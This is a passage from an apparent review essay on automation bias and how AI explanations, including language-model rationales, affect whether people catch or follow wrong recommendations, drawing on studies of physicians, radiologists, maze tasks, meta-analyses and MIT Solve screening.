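Soldiers in air defence have had to make far graver decisions almost as fast. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Less than two weeks later, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, and the resulting launch killed the pilot.

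A human veto offers little protection under such conditions. The software had already reached a conclusion, and the soldiers had a minute and few sources of information to find a reason to reject it. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias if the soldiers had no reasonable chance to check. Telling them to be more vigilant would have helped little without more time or another source of information.

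### When the evidence comes afterwards

Doctors often find out how their patients fare, so experience might gradually teach them to discount a misleading system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who had identified themselves as physicians on a recruitment platform. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. Half of the patients were labelled as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants believed the labels came from an AI system, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

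In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

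In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

The labels influenced which evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, a physician who gave the drug at the average rate for each group would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and about 12 in the "less sensitive" group. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but a physician who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would have thought the labels were right. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for that group.

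Skitka's explanation, that people fail to look, does not fit this result well, because the physicians were shown every outcome. To learn from the outcomes, they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients, which is harder than reading a gauge. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. That justifies their choice of treatment better than their ratings of the drug, because by the time they rated it, the outcomes had shown how well it worked. The experiments also do not show that labels from an AI system are especially persuasive, since an earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public without presenting the labels as the work of AI.

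### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague instead of settling on a diagnosis. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) investigated whether a recommendation makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them leave any question unanswered. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

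In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the last experiment, where the model's answer appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, because when no money was at stake, people with access to it got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. People with access were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30.

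Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants gave more correct answers in all three experiments, and they consulted the model less often where doing so was optional. But they still rarely declined to answer when the model was available. In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake left 8% of the questions unanswered if they could consult the model and 41% if they could not. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a system that is usually right, and answering film trivia for 10 cents is very different from making decisions in a hospital. Still, a system that always proposes a diagnosis could lead doctors to stop investigating too early, even if they would have recognised their own uncertainty without it.

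### Rejecting good advice

In some of the same experiments, people also made the opposite error of rejecting correct recommendations. When the suggested mammogram rating was correct, the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study gave a different one about a fifth of the time. Rosbach and colleagues observed that the pathologists in their study seemed reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the system was right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

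Seeing an algorithm make a mistake is the best-known cause of algorithm aversion, but confidence in one's own judgment also contributes. According to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Their own results fit this, since experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less towards the system's. Such confidence protects people from wrong advice but also leads them to reject advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

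People also tend to give other people's advice too little weight. When they revise a numerical estimate, they typically move only about 30% of the way towards an adviser's figure, although moving halfway would often be more accurate. The experts in Rosbach's study gave the system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. That is more weight than people usually give a human adviser, and it would often be sensible with a good system.

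Whether scepticism helps therefore depends on how often the system is right. People in Marcoccia's experiments did better when they consulted the model less, because it was nearly always wrong. The aid in Skitka's study was usually right, and students who flew without it responded correctly to five fewer events out of 100, even though they had no wrong instructions to follow.

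## What hearing reasons for one answer does to judgment

The students in Skitka's flight task followed wrong instructions that came without reasons, and adding reasons could make a wrong recommendation harder to resist. A doctor who reads why a shadow on an X-ray suggests pneumonia has to imagine, at least briefly, that the patient has pneumonia. Psychologists have found several ways that imagining this could change her judgment. Much of their evidence comes from people who explained things to themselves or each other, so applying it to automated advice is often an inference.

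### Explaining an answer makes it seem likelier

People who explain why something might be true become more confident that it is true. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments on this explanation effect and proposed that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they picture the problem and weigh the evidence, and what information they look for. As a result, they gain confidence in the hypothesis at the expense of the alternatives.

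In an early study described by Tešić and Hahn (2023) in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, people who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters came to believe in the link more strongly than people who had not explained it. Those people came up with the explanations themselves, whereas a doctor reads the system's. Tešić and Hahn therefore tested the effect of reading explanations. They asked 130 people how confident they were in five claims, such as that quarantines ended the Black Death. Half also read a few sentences explaining how each claim might be true, for example that people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Confidence averaged 70.0 out of 100 with the explanations and 58.9 without them.

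Becoming more confident after reading an explanation may be reasonable, since a plausible mechanism is some reason to believe a claim. In a second experiment, 52 people read similar claims as conversations and also rated the speaker. Those who read an explanation rated the speaker more reliable (58.4 compared with 45.0), and this difference statistically accounted for about 90% of the gain in confidence. Because each person rated both the claim and the speaker, it is hard to be sure which rating influenced the other. A later experiment found that explanations raised confidence more when the speaker was unreliable. If the same is true of software, explanations would raise confidence most for unproven systems, but all the speakers in these experiments were people.

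*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) measured people's beliefs about health-related statements before and after they received an AI system's advice. Advice with a plausible explanation changed beliefs somewhat more than advice without one, but receiving advice at all had a much larger effect than adding the explanation.

### Looking for evidence that fits

Once pneumonia is the hypothesis, the doctor may look mainly for signs of pneumonia. In 1978 Mark Snyder and William Swann asked students to find out whether a stranger was an extravert. The students tended to choose questions such as what the stranger would do to liven up a party, and answering these would make almost anyone seem extraverted. Similarly, a doctor might check for a raised white-cell count but not check the patient's ankles for swelling, which can be a sign of heart failure.

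The evidence that a system's reasons cause this kind of confirmatory search is thinner. Some comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), in which 26 people thought aloud while using a model's predictions. Half judged from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with the model's help. For eight cases, the explanation used bars or highlighted words to show how much each factor counted. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

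The highlighting changed how some people read. One said the interface led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another saw the prediction "professor" next to highlighted medical words, decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. This second reader made the evidence fit the proposed answer, as expected from Koehler's account.

But participants also looked for signs that the model was wrong, which is the opposite of confirmatory search. Thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual, and most had experience with machine learning. A busy doctor may not look as hard for errors.

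### Answers that nobody mentions

Hearing reasons for one answer can also make people overlook other answers. In another experiment from 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, people should have assigned those cases to "all other problems", but they raised that share far too little. An explanation that discusses only pneumonia might similarly lead a doctor to overlook a blood clot, which is why some designers show several options instead of one.

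Chen and colleagues' results fit this worry. Sometimes the participant's first answer and the model's prediction were both wrong, so the participant had to think of a different answer. Participants reached the right answer in 3 of 47 such cases with weighted factors or highlighted words, and in 10 of 40 with similar past cases. They sometimes saw another answer among the similar cases, because the screen showed the correct answer for each one. Even in the income task, which had only two possible answers, participants using weighted factors found the right one in 1 of 25 such cases. The study did not test predictions without explanations, so it cannot show that weighted factors made participants do worse.

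### Reasons with nothing in them

People may also respond to the mere presence of a reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some with an empty or "placebic" one ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

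| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason made no difference to large favours, so the experiment does not show that any reason will do, although it became famous as proof of this. The groups were also small. Gelman's *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) gives a standard error of 14 points for the 33-point gap between no reason and an empty reason for small favours, and Gelman considers the data too noisy to support strong claims. A partial replication, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), found that the content of the reason mattered. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said they felt really sick.

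Even if Langer's result is right, it is unclear which row of the table applies to a high-stakes decision. The large favour in her study took more effort to grant than the small one. For a doctor, accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking it, even though the decision has serious consequences.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of ten did in each of the other groups. Trust ratings were also similar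 for empty and real explanations.

With ten people in each group, a difference of four could be due to chance. The text with the salad also had some content, because it promised that the recommendation would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the word "since" that followed it.

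Two other studies found that bad reasons were about as persuasive as no reasons. In *Right, No Matter Why*, bad explanations changed beliefs about as much as no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 80 people guessed whether Eurovision songs had come first or last and then saw a simulated system's predictions. Half also read a fluent text by ChatGPT that attributed the prediction to a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. When the prediction contradicted their own answer, both groups switched only about 8% of the time. The made-up reasons may have had little effect because people were so reluctant to change their answers at all. Those who read them reported slightly more trust, although few people completed that questionnaire. None of them remarked that some texts mentioned things the system supposedly could not know, such as how the singer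 performed.

### Feeling that one understands

Reasons can make people overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how a device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

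Their experiments did not involve automated advice, but Eiband and colleagues' questionnaire suggests that something similar happens with it. Eight of the ten people who received empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data and reached its results, compared with six of the ten who received real explanations and two of the ten who received none. The empty text could not have taught anyone how the app worked. A proper test would, like Rozenblit and Keil's, have asked people to explain how the thing worked and then rate their understanding again. If doctors have the same illusion, those who have read a system's reasons may see less need to open the blood results.

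### What leads people to override a system

Participants in Chen's study often rejected predictions, and their spoken comments show how they came to do so. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant, who knew something about haulage, was sure that truck drivers earn good money and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Others knew which facts mattered and found fault with the explanation on that basis. When the model highlighted "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", one participant took this as a sign that the person was not a professor.

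Participants also drew on what they knew about the limits of such systems, discounting predictions when the explanation gave a lot of weight to gender or when a biography had an unusual format. The clearest warning came from the model's mistakes on similar examples. When participants had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had also misjudged both similar examples, and in 11 of the other 23 cases with similar examples.

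People who had only a weak opinion about the answer tended to defer to the prediction. One spent a long time studying the factors given for an unfamiliar occupation, found none of them implausible, and accepted the prediction. More careful reading would not have helped, because this person could not judge the explanation.

### Giving up a correct answer

When the explanation showed weighted factors, Chen's participants switched from a correct first answer to the model's wrong one in 18 of 31 cases. In eight of the 18, they said they had no strong view. In six, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they followed the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. Some people may have judged the same case differently the second time, but those four cases show that people sometimes follow advice even after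 noticing a bad reason for it.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined the same kind of mistake in 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The system's advice was right half the time by design, and about half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had counted. On average across both groups, participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about once in the 12 tasks and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

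The explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the result, and people who made these two judgments gave up more correct answers. But once Matschak's team adjusted for the two judgments, people who found the system more transparent gave up fewer correct answers. The team concludes that explanations help people reject wrong advice but also make them rely on the system too much, and that the second effect is stronger.

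This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent or competent people found the system. Participants rated the system's transparency and competence after finishing the tasks, so someone who had often followed it may have decided that it must be competent. The two ratings were also so closely correlated (0.77) that separating their effects is difficult. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up correct answers was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of this size.

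The link with responsibility does agree with what Skitka found in the flight task, but that was only a correlation too.

### Explanations that people barely read

All of this assumes that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) assumed the same when they planned the study in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but their data contradicted it. They analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw a system's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The system gave some participants no explanation and showed the others how important each factor was, using highlighting, a bar chart or text.

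In the second of two rounds, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow the instruction. This does not necessarily mean they were careless, because the case was the easiest one and the system had agreed with each of their first answers. Over the whole study, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their final answers were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 67% of the time when they took more than twenty.

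Saving time in this way makes sense when the person and the system are both right. But if a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia and the system gives the same diagnosis, she is unlikely to study the explanation, even though it might have revealed the mistake.

The form of the explanation also seemed to matter when the system disagreed with people. The odds that they switched to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, and about 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting made no clear difference, although it conveyed the same kind of information. This would fit the idea that people take length as a sign of competence. But the researchers tested texts and charts in the second round, with a different system from the first, so part of the difference may come from the system. The estimates are also very imprecise, and the true figure for texts could plausibly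 be anywhere from 2 to 22.

### Can people recognise a weak reason?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more hopeful about human reasoning. They argue that people are uncritical of their own arguments but demanding about other people's, because a listener who accepted any argument would be easy to mislead. If they are right, a doctor should also be able to reject weak reasons from an automated system.

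Chen's truck-driver case and Folkes's copying-machine results support this view, as does *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019). In that study, people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, so they had evidently taken in the content of the explanations.

In the student dropout study, people with AI experience seemed somewhat better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Among those who read the text explanations, 77% of people without AI experience switched to the system's answer when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. But the experienced group also rejected about half of the good advice. These figures are descriptive and come from small subgroups. People's ratings of their own subject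 knowledge made no clear difference to switching, though no participant was a specialist in student support.

A weak reason is a useful warning only if it tends to accompany a wrong recommendation. Nourani's participants judged the explanations and then underestimated the system's accuracy. A few of Chen's participants abandoned correct answers that the model had also given, mainly because they disagreed with a detail of its explanation, such as the exact weight of one factor. A system can also give a sensible reason for a wrong answer. If the text accurately describes the shadow on the man's X-ray, the doctor may find nothing in it to reject, and she would still have to look at his ankles to find the mistake.

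## When an explanation helps people catch an error

Occasionally, an explanation makes a wrong recommendation easy to spot, even for someone who would have missed the error without it. In most experiments, though, adding an explanation to a recommendation has changed people's accuracy very little.

### What happens on average

Several early experiments that found explanations helpful used systems far more accurate than the participants. In one, participants recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with advice and explanations from a system that was right 87% of the time by itself. With a system that much more accurate than they are, people can improve just by accepting more of its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose cases on which people and the system would be about equally accurate. They recruited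 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or to answer law-school admission questions.

Everyone who had help saw the system's recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system was right 84% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and the confidence figure reached 89%, and people who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

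Better-written explanations didn't solve the problem. For the admission questions, the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. Participants who received a wrong recommendation therefore read a competent argument for it.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation did 5% better than people who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes were more obvious here, since most people working alone got those reviews right. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have noticed the mistakes and begun to rely on the system less.

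The team also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with these recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve. They also had to work out the right answer to benefit from doubting a recommendation.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. They did save time and, according to a summary of the study, often improved accuracy. As the follow-rate arithmetic showed, accuracy can improve even as automation bias persists or grows, when the system is usually right.

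### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. They usually express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 percentage points.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and Haag (2026) found 27 for *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both measured how often people classified cases correctly.

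| Meta-analysis | Explained advice compared with | Comparisons (people) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice without explanations | 11 (999) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | No advice | 33 (5,083) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | Advice without explanations | 68 (7,706) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Haag | No advice | 38 (4,589) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

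Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Even the 0.09 may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger gains. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones, and the lower figure could easily be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain was 0.11 for weighted factors, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for explanations of what would have changed the answer.

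*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with a system's help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Results were no better or worse in experiments that provided explanations, and the team suggested that researchers put less effort into studying explanations.

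Their update on generative AI suggests the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. Explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.002). But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it compares different experiments, so those with explanations may have differed in other ways too. Haag's analysis is better evidence for the effect of the explanation itself, because it compares people with and without explanations in the same experiment.

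These averages are weak evidence about mistakes in particular, because a difference near zero can hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, as in Bansal's study. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) is a different kind of review. It covers 35 studies and focuses on how automation bias arises in work with AI.

The averages also hide some large differences between experiments. Schemmer's team estimated from the variation in their sample that the true effect of explanations in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's larger sample, five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation. Explanations therefore seem to make little difference in most settings and a substantial difference in a few.

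### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the recommendation. Suppose a system tells someone that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the person can follow the line, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. This is a real check because the person can see the walls without relying on the system.

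Suppose a system predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and a bar chart shows that her education counted most and her age second. The chart shows how the system reached its answer, but it doesn't help anyone find out what she earns. Highlighted text often has the same weakness. In Fok and Weld's example, a system labels a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. A user has to read the whole review to discover this, which is as much work as judging it without the system.

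For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters more that people can verify an explanation than that it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. For example, a correct route through a maze is just as useful for checking an answer if a second program drew it afterwards. A large model's numerical weights may be perfectly faithful but give a person no practical way to check one answer. Faithful explanations are still valuable to developers looking for faults in a system.

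To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five, and in all five, people using the system did better than both people alone and the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, people using the system did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence figures. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results had been published, so a prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence.

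If a drawn route crosses a wall, the person knows that the route is wrong but not whether the maze can be solved. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A route to the recommended exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to find the other two routes and compare them. They expect showing the shortest route to every exit would help. Diagnosis is more like the maze with three exits, since evidence that fits pneumonia may fit heart failure just as well.

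People cannot verify some answers when they have to decide. A judge, for example, cannot check whether a defendant will reoffend, however good the explanation is. In other cases, the explanation may reveal a serious fault, such as a lung-cancer system highlighting something outside the lung, but the person who notices it still has to work out the right answer.

People also need knowledge of the task to check a recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, a system 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro's team suspects that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. If so, an explanation that helps an expert catch an error could be useless to a beginner.

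### Testing the idea with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants solved mazes by finding which of four possible exits was connected to the start. A simulated system recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies.

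The first experiment varied the difficulty of the task. Some of the 340 participants saw only the recommended exit, while others also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the route went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25 either, although the researchers had expected one. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations and were more accurate overall.

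In the second experiment, some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the line, but following them took more work. People given directions accepted more wrong recommendations than people given the line, in both the medium and the large mazes. They did no better than people given no explanation.

The third experiment made the errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong recommendation, but only 15 people saw it, and each received only three wrong recommendations.

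In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved some of the large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the bonus was larger, and the drawn line again reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that overreliance is not inevitable. Many earlier experiments may have found no effect because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. The maze experiments are limited because every wrong recommendation came with a visibly impossible route, whereas a medical system can give sensible reasons for a wrong answer.

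There is some evidence from a less artificial task. Leichtmann and colleagues ran a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival and found that explanations improved people's decisions (cited in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). This would fit Fok and Weld's argument if the explanations pointed people to features they could check on the mushroom. It also shows that explanations can help without giving anything like the proof a drawn route provides.

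### A simple model of checking

An explanation can make checking easier and also make it seem unnecessary. To see how these effects combine, suppose that a person checks a recommendation only if

(chance of error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss from the error) > cost of checking

The chance of error here is the person's own estimate. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor thinks a recommendation has a 0.10 chance of being wrong, and that a check would have a 0.20 chance of finding the error if there is one. Following a wrong recommendation would do 100 units of harm, so she expects the check to prevent 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 units of harm. If the time and effort of checking are as bad for her as 5 units of harm, she skips the check.

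An explanation that shows her where to look might cut the cost of the check to 1, which makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation also lowers her estimate of the chance of error to 0.02, the check is worth only 0.02 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.4 to her, and she skips it again. At a cost of 1, she will check only while she believes the chance of error is above 0.05.

The explanation could also make the check more likely to find an error. If it raised that chance from 0.20 to 0.80, the check would be worth 1.6 even to a doctor who put the chance of error at 0.02, and she would do it. The line that turned blue at the wall probably helped partly in this way, as well as by making the check quicker.

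Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as weighing the effort and benefits of checking subconsciously, so doctors need not do this arithmetic deliberately. Their experiments changed two of the quantities in the model. Drawing the route made checking easier, and a larger bonus increased the loss from a mistake. But the researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by not telling participants how accurate the system was and by giving no feedback during the main task. Their experiments are therefore a poor test of whether persuasive reasons stop people from checking by making an error seem less likely. Bansal's results look more like that case, though his team did not measure how likely participants thought an error was.

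The model also implies that skipping a check can be sensible even when the recommendation turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for a similar reason. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person should accept its advice, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people followed the system or their own judgment according to which was more likely to be right, given what they knew beforehand. That standard still requires people to estimate the chance of error well, and a persuasive explanation can distort the estimate.

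### When the workings hide the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people exactly how a simple model calculates its answer helps them find its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, multiplied each by a fixed number of dollars and added up the results. Some people saw these dollar amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone could see all eight features.

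The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers used this flaw to invent a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. Anyone who saw the numbers had enough information to find the mistake.

In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting the prices it would give. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's prices followed those, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the workings of either model stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same results.

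This supports Fok and Weld's distinction between showing how a model works and helping people verify its answer. It also reveals a drawback that the maze experiments did not: in terms of the checking model, showing the workings lowered the chance that a check would find the error. The numbers seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself, so they missed its strange layout. The participants in these two experiments were lay people paid a flat $2.50, so they also had little to lose by missing the error.

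The later experiments support the explanation based on attention. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a message beside each unusual apartment that pointed out its odd combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings were again worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't, but the difference almost disappeared when the message was shown.

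## Rationales written by language models

When a model makes an error for an odd reason, its heatmap or list of weighted factors sometimes looks odd too, as the highlighted bones did in Jabbour's trial. A language model's rationale often gives no such warning, because the model can write a fluent case for almost any answer. For the man with the swollen ankles, it can cite the shadow in his right lung if a doctor asks why he has pneumonia, or his ankles if she asks why he has heart failure. Both explanations may read as if a competent colleague wrote them.

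A language model produces its recommendation and its rationale the same way, adding a word or part of a word at a time according to patterns in its training text. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues therefore treat such rationales as plausible stories that fit the recommendation, not as faithful explanations of how the model reached it.

The tone of a rationale can also vary while the answer stays the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course. They changed only the last instruction, which asked for a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions for 55 of 58 students. A confident tone may therefore reflect the instruction and be a poor guide to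 how likely the answer is to be right.

Developers can tie a written rationale more closely to a model's workings. In a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, reviewed by Marusich's team, a language model turned the computed weights of the factors in a model's decisions into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the weights alone in 93% of cases. They also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but were no more likely to agree with its decisions.

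### Screening projects for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose, with up to $1 million in funding. Lane and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community screeners review 48 submissions to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and decide whether each was good enough to reach the next round. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and named the criteria that a failing one did not meet.

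Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with a rationale.

Screeners who saw recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those who did not. Rationales made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission or failing it on objective criteria, which depended on measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment, screeners followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale.

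This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A screener can check a measurable fact in the application with or without a rationale. An idea's originality is much harder to check, so a rationale may give the screener an argument for rejection that they can't easily test.

Experts and community screeners responded similarly. But the team counted MIT Solve employees, financial sponsors and reviewers as experts, so the result leaves open whether knowledge of global health offers protection.

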